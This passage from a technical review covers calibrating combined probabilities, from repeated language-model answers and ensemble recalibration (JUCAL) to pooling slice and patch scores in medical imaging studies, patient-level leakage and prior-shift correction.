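The share of votes for a class estimates its probability if each vote is a random draw from a model's output. If a hundred models each voted for class 1 with probability 0.6, about 60 would vote for it. Repeated answers from a language model work this way.

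### Repeated answers from a language model

A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives its most frequent answer. The model chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, so the fraction of times it gives an answer estimates the probability it assigns to that answer. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, this fraction also averages over the lines of reasoning it might produce.

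More samples make this estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the true probability that the answer is right. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.95 and such answers are right 70% of the time, the share of samples that give it approaches 0.95. Samples from very confident models hardly vary. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.999 will produce that answer ten times in a row 99% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

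The share is therefore miscalibrated in the same way as the model. Sampling answer letters thousands of times from the overconfident chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested would have given shares with almost the same ECEs as the models' own probabilities.

The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which works like the temperature in temperature scaling. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the logits, which can raise the share of the most frequent answer from 0.67 to 0.87 without any change to the model. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 1.

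Small samples add another error, because luck partly determines which answer is most frequent. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one among five samples has an average share of 0.69, not 0.5. A recalibration map can correct for this on average, but it must be fitted with the same number of samples and temperature as the system will use.

Changing the prompt between samples might help more than repeating it, because it also averages over the model's sensitivity to wording. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) varied the instructions and worked examples in the prompt, then combined a model's answers by majority vote, mean probability or maximum probability. It reports that combining answers lowered calibration error by 43% on average across seven classification datasets without making the answers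 worse, and it recommends the maximum. The size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the paper's calibration errors are too large to be consistent with the accuracy and log loss reported with them.

### Calibrating uncertainty and disagreement separately

An average of 0.8 can come from two models that both output 0.8, or from one that outputs 0.99 and another that outputs 0.61. Pool-then-calibrate has to treat the two cases alike, because it uses only the average. *JUCAL* introduces a method of the same name that fits one parameter for the members' own uncertainty and another for their disagreement. If f_m is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the mean of these vectors, the combined probabilities are

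p = (1/M) × the sum over all members of softmax([f̄ + c_2(f_m − f̄)] / c_1).

The first parameter, c_1, is an ordinary temperature that applies to every member. The second, c_2, multiplies each member's distance from the mean logits. If c_2 is 0, the members become identical and the method reduces to logit averaging with a temperature. If c_2 is 1, it is the same as joint scaling. Values above 1 exaggerate the disagreement, which lowers confidence where the members differ and changes nothing where they agree. With c_1 = 1, the two cases above become:

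| Members' outputs | c_2 = 0 | c_2 = 1 | c_2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 and 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Fitting to the calibration set determines whether disagreement counts for more or less. A grid search finds the pair of values with the lowest log loss on that set, and a second search on a finer grid around that pair refines it. The fitting took less than 13 minutes on an ordinary processor, even with 112,000 calibration cases and 50 members.

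The main tests used six text classification tasks and existing predictions from fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. For each task, a greedy procedure built ensembles of 5 and 50 members by repeatedly adding the model that most improved the log loss on validation data. These are the log losses on test data for models trained on the full datasets:

| Task | 50 members, no recalibration | 50 members, pool-then-calibrate | 50 members, JUCAL | 5 members, JUCAL |
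|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 0.0349 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 | 0.0290 |
| News (4 topics) | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| SetFit (3 classes) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Tweets (3 sentiments) | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.101 |

A single temperature barely helped these ensembles. JUCAL lowered the log loss by a further 2% to 13%, which suggests that the main problem was the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty rather than general over- or underconfidence.

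JUCAL also improved the ranking of cases, because disagreement between models contains information that is lost in averaging. On SetFit, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the probabilities separate the classes, rose from 0.923 to 0.937, while pool-then-calibrate left it unchanged. The average number of classes needed to include the correct one 99% of the time fell from 2.65 to 2.23.

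The advantage was smaller for models trained on a tenth of the data. With 50 members, JUCAL had a lower log loss than pool-then-calibrate on four of the six tasks, tied on the tweets and was 0.0002 worse on IMDB. The paper also promotes using JUCAL to replace 50 members with 5, which would cut the compute needed for predictions to about a tenth. Five members with JUCAL beat 50 with pool-then-calibrate on four of the six full datasets, but on only one of the six smaller ones.

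The results for calibrate-then-pool partly agree with those of Rahaman and Thiery. The method was one of the worst by ECE but came second to JUCAL on the other measures. JUCAL's ECE was as good or better in every text experiment.

The paper also reports gains for image networks on standard datasets of small photographs, digits and clothing. But it describes itself as preliminary, and it used large calibration sets, with at least 5,000 labelled texts for every language task. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans would have to estimate c_2 mostly from the few scans on which the members disagree, so the estimate could be very imprecise.

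## Why the mean over slices or patches is not the patient's probability

Most slices of an ill patient's scan can look healthy. If a tumour appears on 5 of 100 slices, the mean of the slice probabilities may be about 0.06 even though the patient almost certainly has cancer.

### From many scores to one number

A typical system cuts the image into pieces, runs a network on each piece and reduces the scores to one number. Campanella, Silva and Fuchs (2018), in *Terabyte-scale Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Classification and Localization in Pathology*, built such a system to find prostate cancer in needle biopsies. Their software divides the whole-slide image into a grid of patches and discards those without tissue, which leaves about 1,000 per biopsy at the highest magnification. The network gives each patch a probability of cancer. The software calls the biopsy cancerous if at least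 one patch exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, so the classification depends only on the highest probability.

Other systems use the mean. *Vision-Language Model Based Multi-Expert Fusion for CT Image Classification* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one part resamples every chest CT scan to 24 slices, averages the 24 softmax outputs and uses the mean as the scan's probability of COVID-19.

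A compromise is to average only the k highest scores. Another is to weight each score by itself, one of the rules in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of sound recordings. For scores p_1, …, p_n this gives

(p_1² + … + p_n²) / (p_1 + … + p_n).

Noisy-OR is the probability that at least one piece shows disease, if the pieces are independent:

1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n).

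The rules can disagree widely. Here are three scans of 100 slices, in which every slice scores either 0.99 or 0.01:

| Rule | Five slices at 0.99 | One slice at 0.99 | No slice at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the top 5 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Mean weighted by score | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Noisy-OR | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.63 |

Many systems for whole-slide images learn a weight for each patch instead of taking a plain mean. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, which *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) describes as the routine approach. One network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a second, small network gives the patch a weight called its attention. The system then classifies the weighted average of the feature vectors. This produces one softmax output per patient without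 averaging probabilities, but that output can still be overconfident.

Combining the patches before classifying them can also preserve information. *BagShift* (2026) compares combining before and after classification on PANDA, a set of prostate biopsies, using 20 regions from each image. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the reference grades, averaging the model's 20 regional predictions scored 8.7 points lower than pooling the same patches and classifying them once.

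Attention weights are not probabilities of disease either. Li and Su (2026) point out in *GCE-MIL* that the weights are trained to improve the classification, not to mark diseased tissue. They found that removing the patches selected by attention barely changed the prediction.

### The mean measures extent

A slice score is usually meant as the probability that the slice shows disease. In the scan with five high scores, the scores add up to 5.9, which is the expected number of diseased slices if each score is correct. Dividing by the 100 slices gives the mean, 0.059, which is the expected share of diseased slices. The mean is a reasonable estimate of how far the disease extends, but the probability that the patient has cancer can be high even when a tumour appears in only a few slices.

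The mean would be the patient's probability if doctors diagnosed patients by picking one slice at random and reporting what it showed. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, call essentially this model the "collective assumption" and give it as the formal justification for averaging. They contrast it with the standard assumption that one positive piece makes the whole case positive, and note that the plain mean can't represent that rule.

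Herzog, Murina and colleagues (2020) collected scans from 355 stroke patients for *Integrating uncertainty in deep neural networks for MRI based stroke analysis*. Only 3,120 of the 10,532 slices showed a lesion. Even a perfect classifier, which gives 1 to every slice with a lesion and 0 to the rest, would produce a mean over each patient's slices of only about 0.3 on average. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss most of these patients.

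The mean also depends on how much healthy tissue the scan covers. If the scan with the tumour on five slices had stopped after 50 slices, the mean would have been 0.108 instead of 0.059. Cutting the same region into slices half as thick would make little difference, because it would double both the number of slices with tumour and the number without.

### When every slice inherits the patient's label

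Labelling individual slices takes a radiologist's time, while the patient's diagnosis is already on record, so developers often give every slice the patient's label. *Deep learning-based framework for slide-based histopathological image analysis* notes that this labels normal tissue from a cancer patient as cancerous.

Inherited labels also make a slice's score the probability that the slice comes from an ill patient, whether or not it shows disease. Suppose half of all patients are ill, each has a lesion on 5 of 100 slices, and the other slices look the same as those of healthy patients. For every 100 normal-looking slices from healthy patients, there are 95 from ill ones. The correct score is therefore 95/195, or 0.487, for a normal-looking slice and 1 for a slice with a lesion.

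These slice scores are perfectly calibrated. Their mean is nearly the same for an ill patient (0.513) and a healthy one (0.487), even though a single slice with a lesion is enough to tell the two apart.

Another option is to apply the loss to the mean itself, as Bai and colleagues do. This doesn't solve the problem if the network scores each slice separately. To raise the mean for ill patients, it has to raise the score of normal-looking slices, which also raises the mean for healthy patients. In this example, the cross-entropy is lowest when normal-looking slices score 0.474:

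| Training method | Score of a normal-looking slice | Mean, ill patient | Mean, healthy patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each slice has its own label | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Each slice has the patient's label | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.487 |
| The mean has the patient's label | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.474 |

The correct probabilities are 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. All three methods rank ill patients above healthy ones, but the gap is so small that slight differences in staining or scanner settings could hide it.

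This may explain a result in *Quantitative Evaluation of Multiple Instance Learning Reliability For WSIs Classification* (Keshvarikhojasteh, 2024). On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node images in which some tumours are tiny, a model that averaged patch probabilities had an area under the ROC curve of 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. Taking the maximum gave 0.766, and attention gave 0.847. Yet of all the models tested, the averaging model's patch scores matched the pathologists' tumour outlines best, so it found the tumours but lost that information when it averaged the scores. On CATCH, a set of dog skin tumours of seven types, averaging reached 0.983, almost the same as attention, probably because the tumours fill much more of each image.

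Inherited labels can be especially harmful when disease is patchy. Ye, Xia and Yang (2021), in *Explainable AI for COVID-19 CT Classifiers*, trained two networks on CT slices with inherited labels, and both classified only about 54% of scans correctly. Their method, which learned from whole scans, reached 89%. It also differed from the two networks in design, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

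### Ten slices that agree

When slices inherit the patient's label, each slice score estimates the probability that the patient is ill. Suppose half of all patients are ill and ten slices from one patient each score 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the slices are independent given the diagnosis, the combined odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If the slices are copies of one another, they contain no more evidence than one slice, and the patient's probability is 0.8. The mean is 0.8 in both cases.

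Real slices fall in between. Neighbouring slices show almost the same anatomy, and all the slices come from the same body and scanner, so an old scar or a movement during the scan can mislead the network on many of them. *Piloting a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Nuclear BAP1 Immunohistochemical Expression* (Zhang, Kalirai and colleagues, 2020), a study of eye tumours, describes patches from the same image as "highly correlated".

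One can picture this with an effective number of slices:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where ρ is the average correlation between slice results among patients with the same diagnosis. The combined odds in the example are then 4 to the power n_eff:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of slices | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.999999 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.9993 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

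With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand slices would count as slightly less than two independent ones, and the combined probability would stay below 0.942.

This is only an illustration. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes the same discount for combining evidence from related documents, and says that it is exact only at the two extremes. In the earlier example, where model B copies model A for half of the patients, the correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.33 effective tests and a probability of 0.864. The correct value is 0.857. The formula is not guaranteed to be this close for real slices, whose correlations vary with distance and from patient to patient.

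### More slices, more false alarms

Taking the maximum over slices avoids diluting a small lesion, but each additional slice adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose each slice of a healthy patient has a 1% chance of a falsely high score, independently of the others. With 100 slices, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so 63% of healthy patients would get a false alarm. With 1,000 patches and the same error rate, nearly all of them would. If the errors cluster in the same patients, fewer patients get a false alarm.

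A system that uses the maximum therefore needs an extremely low error rate per piece. The system built by Campanella and colleagues raised false alarms in 3.7% of cancer-free test biopsies. If errors were independent and every biopsy had 1,000 patches, that would mean about one false alarm per 27,000 patches. Their training method helps because each round uses only the highest-scoring patch of each biopsy, so in healthy biopsies it always pushes down the worst false alarm. Relying on one patch can make training slow and unstable, so *iMIL4PATH*, a system for bowel tissue, trains on several of the highest-scoring patches.

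Noisy-OR has a similar problem even when no slice scores high. If all 100 slices score 0.01, it gives the patient a probability of 0.63. This would be correct if each slice independently had a 1% chance of showing disease. But suppose 10% of patients are ill and each has lesions on 10 of 100 slices. Then 1% of all slices show disease, and a network that gives every slice 0.01 is calibrated. Noisy-OR gives every patient 0.63 and the mean gives every patient 0.01, while the correct probability is 0.10.

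Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found this in speech recognition. Their network gave one speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 short stretches of a recording, and noisy-OR combined these into 0.93. The sound was present, so the loss was already low, and raising any individual score would have reduced it only slightly. They concluded that noisy-OR suits only small collections.

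Ye and colleagues reduce the number of terms in the noisy-OR by dividing a scan into sections of about eight slices and averaging the highest scores in each section. A scan of 100 slices has 12 sections. If each section scores 0.01, the result is 0.11 instead of 0.63. This is better, but the result still depends on the length of the scan.

The number of slices or patches can vary greatly between patients. *Pathologist-level classification of histologic patterns on resected lung adenocarcinoma slides* reports an average of 9,267 patches per image, with a standard deviation of 8,351. Resampling every scan to the same number of slices, as Bai and colleagues do, removes this variation, but the mean still dilutes the signal from a small lesion.

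### Recalibrating on whole patients

All these rules produce a score that may rise with the probability of disease without being equal to it. The practical solution is to recalibrate that score on a calibration set with one score and one diagnosis per patient. Recalibrating the slice probabilities first doesn't replace this step, because calibrated slice probabilities still produced wrong patient probabilities in the examples above.

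Platt scaling can raise a diluted mean of 0.059 above 0.5, which temperature scaling can't do. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) builds a similar correction into the network by passing the mean through an S-shaped curve with a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.03 and a slope parameter of 100, a mean of 0.059 becomes 0.95 and a mean of 0.01 becomes 0.08. Because the network learns the threshold from its training data, its output still needs checking on new patients.

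Recalibration also corrects distortions that don't come from combining slices. Only 20% of the biopsies in the prostate study contained cancer, so Campanella and colleagues gave cancerous cases a weight of 0.9 in the loss and healthy ones 0.1. With those weights, a case whose true probability of cancer is 0.1 has the lowest expected loss at an output of 0.5. Their threshold of 0.5 may therefore suit their purpose, but the output is not the probability of cancer.

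The size of the calibration set is the number of patients, not the number of slices. Zhang and colleagues had 30,693 medium-sized patches in their test set, from only 44 tumours. For one network, they give a 95% confidence interval of 0.900 to 0.907 for the area under the ROC curve on patches, which would be plausible for thousands of independent cases but is too narrow for 44 tumours. They kept all patches from one image together when they divided their data into training and test sets. A patient's slices likewise need to stay together when a calibration set is split off, because having them on both sides makes the results look better than they are.

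### Patients with the same score

A patient with five slices at 0.99 and 95 at 0.01 has a mean of 0.059, and so does a patient with 100 blurry slices that all score 0.059. The first almost certainly has a lesion and the second may well be healthy, but any recalibration that uses only the mean gives them the same probability. Recalibrating the mean on CAMELYON16 could make its probabilities match the observed frequencies, but because its area under the curve is 0.581, most patients would get a probability close to the base rate. Someone who wants to find small lesions needs a better rule for combining the slice or patch probabilities before recalibrating.

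The maximum has the same limitation when scans differ in length. Herzog and colleagues' scans had between 21 and 46 slices. If each slice from a healthy patient independently had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, 19% of healthy patients with 21 slices would get one, compared with 37% of those with 46. If half of the patients are ill and the system detects 95% of them at either length, a patient with an alarm has an 83% chance of being ill after the shorter scan and 72% after the longer one. If the two lengths are equally common, a calibration map based on the alarm alone gives 77% for both.

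Counting positive pieces can be even more misleading. In an example from Wu, a conclusion has a prior probability of 0.2, and each document has a 90% chance of supporting it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If two documents support the conclusion, its probability is 0.39 when there are three documents in total but 0.001 when there are six, because the documents that don't support it count heavily against it. Normal slices are much weaker evidence against disease, because ill patients have many of them too.

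A map with several inputs, such as the mean, the maximum and the number of slices, can make some of these distinctions. Herzog and colleagues trained a small network to predict stroke from a patient's five highest slice scores, and tested it on other patients. It was right for 95.7% of them, compared with 93.2% for the maximum. The maximum was also the worst calibrated of their rules, although the calibration errors were small for all of them. They trained the small network partly on patients whose slices had also been used to train the network that scored the slices. This could have made those patients' scores too confident, but they found no serious difference from the scores of new patients.

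## What studies of scans and tissue slides have found

Studies that measured calibration after combining the outputs for a scan or a biopsy found calibration errors from about 0.02 to more than 0.3. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some studies measured it per patient and others per image.

### Coeliac disease

Coeliac disease damages the lining of the small intestine, and pathologists often diagnose it from biopsies. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, trained 12 classifiers on 9,958 whole-slide images from 8,421 adults. They recalibrated each classifier separately with logistic regression, a form of Platt scaling, using only each patient's highest-scoring image. The adult data contained extra coeliac cases, so they weighted the cases to match how common the disease is in routine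 practice.

For a new patient, the system averages the 12 recalibrated probabilities for each image and reports the highest average, without recalibrating it. In theory, this procedure can make the reported probability too low. Suppose one classifier gives a patient's two images 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Each classifier's highest probability is 0.8, but both images average 0.5, so the system reports 0.5.

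The researchers tested the system on 708 children from two other hospitals, 86 of whom had the disease. The ECE was 0.031 with ten bins. They also report an ECE of 0.005 for adults, but warn that this may be too low because they measured it on the data used for recalibration.

The error rates that the study gives for different thresholds allow a rough check of whether the probabilities are too high or too low, because they imply these counts:

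| Predicted probability | Children | With coeliac disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 455 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% to 10% | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% to 50% | 89 | 17 | 19% |
| 50% to 65% | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 65% to 85% | 52 | 45 | 87% |
| 85% or more | 12 | 12 | 100% |

Of the 79 children with a predicted probability of at least 50%, 69 (87%) had the disease. Their average prediction can't have been above 83%, even if every child was at the top of their range, so the high probabilities were somewhat too low in this sample. But the 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from 78% to 93%, so the gap could be due to chance rather than an underconfident system.

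The low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration, because 540 of the 708 children fall into the lowest bin. If the whole error came from the other 168, the average gap between their predicted probabilities and the observed rate of disease would be 0.13. Some of the error is probably noise, since even a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 with so few children in the upper bins. The evidence is stronger at the low end, where none of the 540 children with a predicted probability below 10% had the disease.

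Jaeckle and colleagues also compared the mean score with the maximum in 113 children who had biopsies from two parts of the duodenum. The area under the ROC curve was 0.966 for the mean and 0.957 for the maximum, which is not a significant difference. Using either part alone gave lower values, 0.918 and 0.871. The area under the curve measures only how well the scores rank patients. Each child also had only two images, so averaging can lower a single high score by no more than half.

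### Stomach cancer

A low top-label ECE can also hide a consistent error in the probability of disease. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, collected 5,036 whole-slide images of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals. They tested on each hospital after training on the other four. Their system averages the malignancy probabilities of two models that use patches of different sizes. Its top-label ECE was 0.053, but its malignancy probabilities were too low by 0.108 on average.

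The top-label ECE can be smaller because errors in the two classes can cancel. Suppose the system gives half of the images a malignancy probability of 0.8 when the true rate is 0.9, and the other half 0.2 when the true rate is 0.3. Its confidence is always 0.8 and its predictions are right 80% of the time, so the top-label ECE is zero. Yet every malignancy probability is too low by 0.1.

The researchers trained both models with focal loss before averaging them. The focal loss, the averaging and the change of hospital could each have contributed to the error. They note that a temperature fitted on validation data could reduce the error, but they didn't fit one. If the probabilities are too low across the whole range, Platt scaling should work better because it can shift them all upwards.

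### Comparing the rules for combining pieces

In the stroke study by Herzog and colleagues, networks that were fairly well calibrated on single slices sometimes gave much worse probabilities for whole patients. The researchers measured the average squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies in 20 bins. The square roots of their scores give the typical size of the gap:

| Network | Single slices | Highest slice per patient | Small network on the five highest slices |
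|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average of many MC dropout runs | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| The same, with neighbouring slices as extra input | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Herzog and colleagues describe all the patient-level scores as close to zero, which is generous because a squared gap of 0.05 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.22. Averaging over dropout runs improved calibration on slices, but not on patients when they took the maximum over slices. The small network did better, probably because they trained it on patient diagnoses, so it could correct the probabilities while combining them. With 511 patients spread over 20 bins, some of each gap is due to chance. The study didn't include the mean over slices.

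There is a direct test of the mean for pixels. Ahmed, Mwalili and Elbashir (2026), in *A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis*, studied 292 microscope images, one per patient, for signs of a parasitic skin disease. Their network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a parasite. They then compared several ways of turning these into one probability per image:

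| Rule | Area under the ROC curve | Infected images detected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.990 | 0.7% | 0.657 |
| 90th percentile | 0.967 | 71.3% | 0.225 |
| 95th percentile | 0.983 | 88.1% | 0.089 |
| Mean of the five highest pixels | 1.000 | 100% | 0.030 |
| Maximum | 1.000 | 100% | 0.031 |

The mean ranked the images almost perfectly but missed nearly every infection. This dilution is expected because parasites cover only a small part of an image.

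Ahmed and colleagues then recalibrated the image probabilities. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.120 to 0.023 and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.046, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.156. The original probabilities were mostly too low, and temperature scaling can't move a probability from below 0.5 to above it.

The exact calibration errors are unreliable, but the mean's failure is too large to depend on them. The researchers say they recalibrated the maximum, but their results before recalibration match the row for the 95th percentile. The maximum already had a Brier score of 0.031, about the same as the 0.030 they report after isotonic regression, so it may not have needed recalibration. The reported rates also imply a test set with 143 infected images and 9 uninfected ones, although the whole dataset has only 138 infected images.

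Another option is to combine a patient's images before classifying them. Koyun, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI*, with 400 whole-slide images from 122 breast cancer patients. They used six multiple-instance designs to predict two molecular properties of the tumours. For each patient, they compared the prediction from one randomly chosen image with one from the patches of all that patient's images together.

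Using all the images lowered the Brier score by 0.009 to 0.106 for every design and both properties. At least part of this improvement came from better separation of the patients, since the area under the ROC curve also rose by 0.026 to 0.073. The reliability diagrams remained uneven, so the combined probabilities would still need recalibration.

### Disagreement between pathology models

Pathology foundation models are large networks, pretrained on tissue images, that turn patches into feature vectors. *When Foundation Models Disagree* introduces CALIFUSE, a method that treats disagreement between several such models as a sign of uncertainty. Each model has its own classifier, which outputs class probabilities for the whole image and for each of several chunks of it.

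CALIFUSE first combines the probabilities for the whole image. If all the classifiers predict the same class, it takes the output of the most confident one. If only some agree, it averages the two most confident members of the largest group, and if they all predict different classes, it averages everything. It then computes a decision score from the combined probabilities q:

decision score = 1 − H(q) / log C,

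where H is the Shannon entropy and C is the number of classes. The score is 1 if q is certain and 0 if all classes are equally likely.

A second score measures how much the chunks differ:

evidence score = 1 − JS / log C.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average chunk output minus the average entropy of the chunk outputs. It is zero when all chunks have the same output. The final confidence is the mean of the two scores.

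For example, if there are two classes and q gives one of them a probability of 0.9, the decision score is 0.53. If all chunks agree, the evidence score is 1 and the confidence is 0.77. If the class gets 0.9 in half of the chunks and 0.1 in the other half, the evidence score is 0.47 and the confidence falls to 0.50. Chunks can differ like this even when all the models agree about each one, because a tumour may fill only part of the image. The formula doesn't guarantee that the confidence matches the probability of being right, so only a test can show whether it is calibrated.

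The researchers tested CALIFUSE on seven tasks with five foundation models. They compared it with plain averaging and with the best single model, and found these ECEs:

| Task | Classes | Best single model | Plain averaging | CALIFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.059 |
| Bladder cancer | 2 | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.084 |
| Kidney cancer | 3 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Glioma (brain tumour) | 4 | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.072 |
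| Sarcoma (soft-tissue tumour) | 6 | 0.344 | 0.335 | 0.175 |
| Brain tumours, broad groups | 11 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Brain tumours, detailed types | 30 | 0.209 | 0.190 | 0.076 |

CALIFUSE had the lowest ECE on every task except kidney cancer, though it was practically tied with averaging on the broad groups of brain tumours. For kidney cancer, averaging had the lower ECE with five models and CALIFUSE had the lower ECE with three or four, but these differences were all smaller than the variation between test folds. CALIFUSE had the better Brier score for kidney cancer, at 0.093 compared with 0.115.

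Plain averaging was underconfident in nearly every bin of the researchers' three reliability diagrams. Fitting a temperature after averaging can often correct this kind of error, but they didn't recalibrate either method. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CALIFUSE gives better probabilities than pool-then-calibrate. The baseline also averaged the classifiers' separate confidence scores, so its ECE may differ from that of an ordinary softmax average.

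The evidence that disagreement helps to rank cases is stronger. The researchers accepted images from most to least confident and averaged the error rate over all possible stopping points. For 30 types of brain tumour, the result was 0.174 with plain averaging and 0.110 with CALIFUSE. CALIFUSE had the best result on all seven tasks, whether it used three, four or five models. A temperature fitted after averaging could hardly have matched this, because it changes the order of cases little or not at all.

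### The same patient in training and test data

A model can seem far better calibrated than it is if slices from one patient appear in both the training and the test data. Li and Oluwadare (2026) measured this effect in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of brain tumour. They divided the slices into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

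They did this in two ways. The first kept all slices of a patient in the same part. The second assigned slices individually, with the same number of each tumour type in each part as before, and 224 of the 233 patients ended up in more than one part. These are the results for slices, where balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the three tumour types:

| Network | ECE, split by patient | ECE, split by image | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Balanced accuracy, split by image |
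|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0321 | 0.0034 | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0383 | 0.0093 | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0320 | 0.0076 | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0228 | 0.0040 | 94.6% | 97.7% |

The ResNet-50's ECE was more than nine times as high on new patients as it was when the data were split by image. In that split, the network had usually trained on other slices of the same tumour, so it could be both very confident and right. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't have prevented this overlap, since Li and Oluwadare found none.

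In a further experiment, the researchers kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices with other slices from the test patients. This raised balanced accuracy by between 0.2 and 5.9 percentage points, but only one of the four main comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The networks didn't necessarily recognize individual patients, because slices from one patient also share scanner settings and tumour location, and the experiment couldn't separate these influences.

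If the calibration set shares patients with the training set, the fitted temperature will likewise be too close to 1 for new patients.

### Error bars that count patients

Even with a correct split, error bars are too narrow if they treat each slice as a separate case. The brain MRI data have about 13 slices per patient. If errors on slices from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula would give an effective number of 1.9 slices per patient. The 3,064 slices would then contain about as much information as 430 independent ones, and the correct error bars would be 2.7 times as wide as the naive ones.

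Resampling by patient doesn't require knowing the correlation. Li and Oluwadare drew patients at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They kept the number of patients with each tumour type fixed and included every slice from each patient they drew. They then recalculated the ECE for both ways of splitting the data, repeated the procedure 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. For the ResNet-50, the split by image lowered the ECE by 0.029, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.046.

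These intervals account only for variation in which patients were sampled, not for variation from retraining the networks. Resampling also doesn't remove the upward bias of binned ECE.

Vanchhay and colleagues resampled whole-slide images instead of patients when they compared their models, so the intervals are too narrow if some patients contributed several images. Rudnicka, Szczepanski and Pregowska (2025) kept patients separate throughout in *Spiking Neural Networks for CT-Based Liver Lesion Presence Classification*. They took the highest slice probability as the patient's probability and included ECE among their patient-level measures. But one of their datasets has only 131 patients, which leaves about 26 for each test, so even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE near 0.1.

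Calibration checks still seem to be uncommon in this field. Jaeckle and colleagues write that earlier AI studies of coeliac disease did little to assess calibration, and Ahmed and colleagues make a similar point about deep learning in diagnosis. Researchers who do measure calibration don't always measure it at the patient level. The ECEs for stomach cancer, CALIFUSE and brain MRI are all for single images, so a doctor can't use them to judge how far to trust a probability that combines all of a patient's images.

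## When the data differ from those used for calibration

Recalibration makes probabilities match the frequencies in one calibration set. If a hospital fits a temperature on last year's patients, the probabilities are calibrated for similar patients. Another hospital may need a different temperature, and two subgroups of one population may also need different temperatures.

A disease may be rarer in a screening programme than in a specialist clinic, while the scans of ill people and of healthy people look the same in both places. The scans may also look different, for instance because of a new scanner. Probabilities can be corrected exactly for a change in how common each class is, but generally not for a change in the images. In practice, both changes often happen together.

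### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a network is calibrated on 1,000 patients, half of them ill, and gives 200 of them a probability of 0.5. Of those 200, 100 are ill and 100 are healthy, so a fifth of each group gets this output. In a screening programme with 100 ill people and 900 healthy ones, a fifth of each group is 20 ill people and 180 healthy ones, so only 10% of the people with an output of 0.5 are ill.

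Bayes' theorem gives the correction for any number of classes:

new p_k ∝ old p_k × (new frequency of class k / old frequency of class k).

The correction divides out the old prior, as the product rule does, but then multiplies by the new one. In the example, 0.5 becomes 0.1, 0.9 becomes 0.5 and 0.99 becomes 0.92. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.2 from every output. Temperature scaling can't do this because it leaves 0.5 unchanged.

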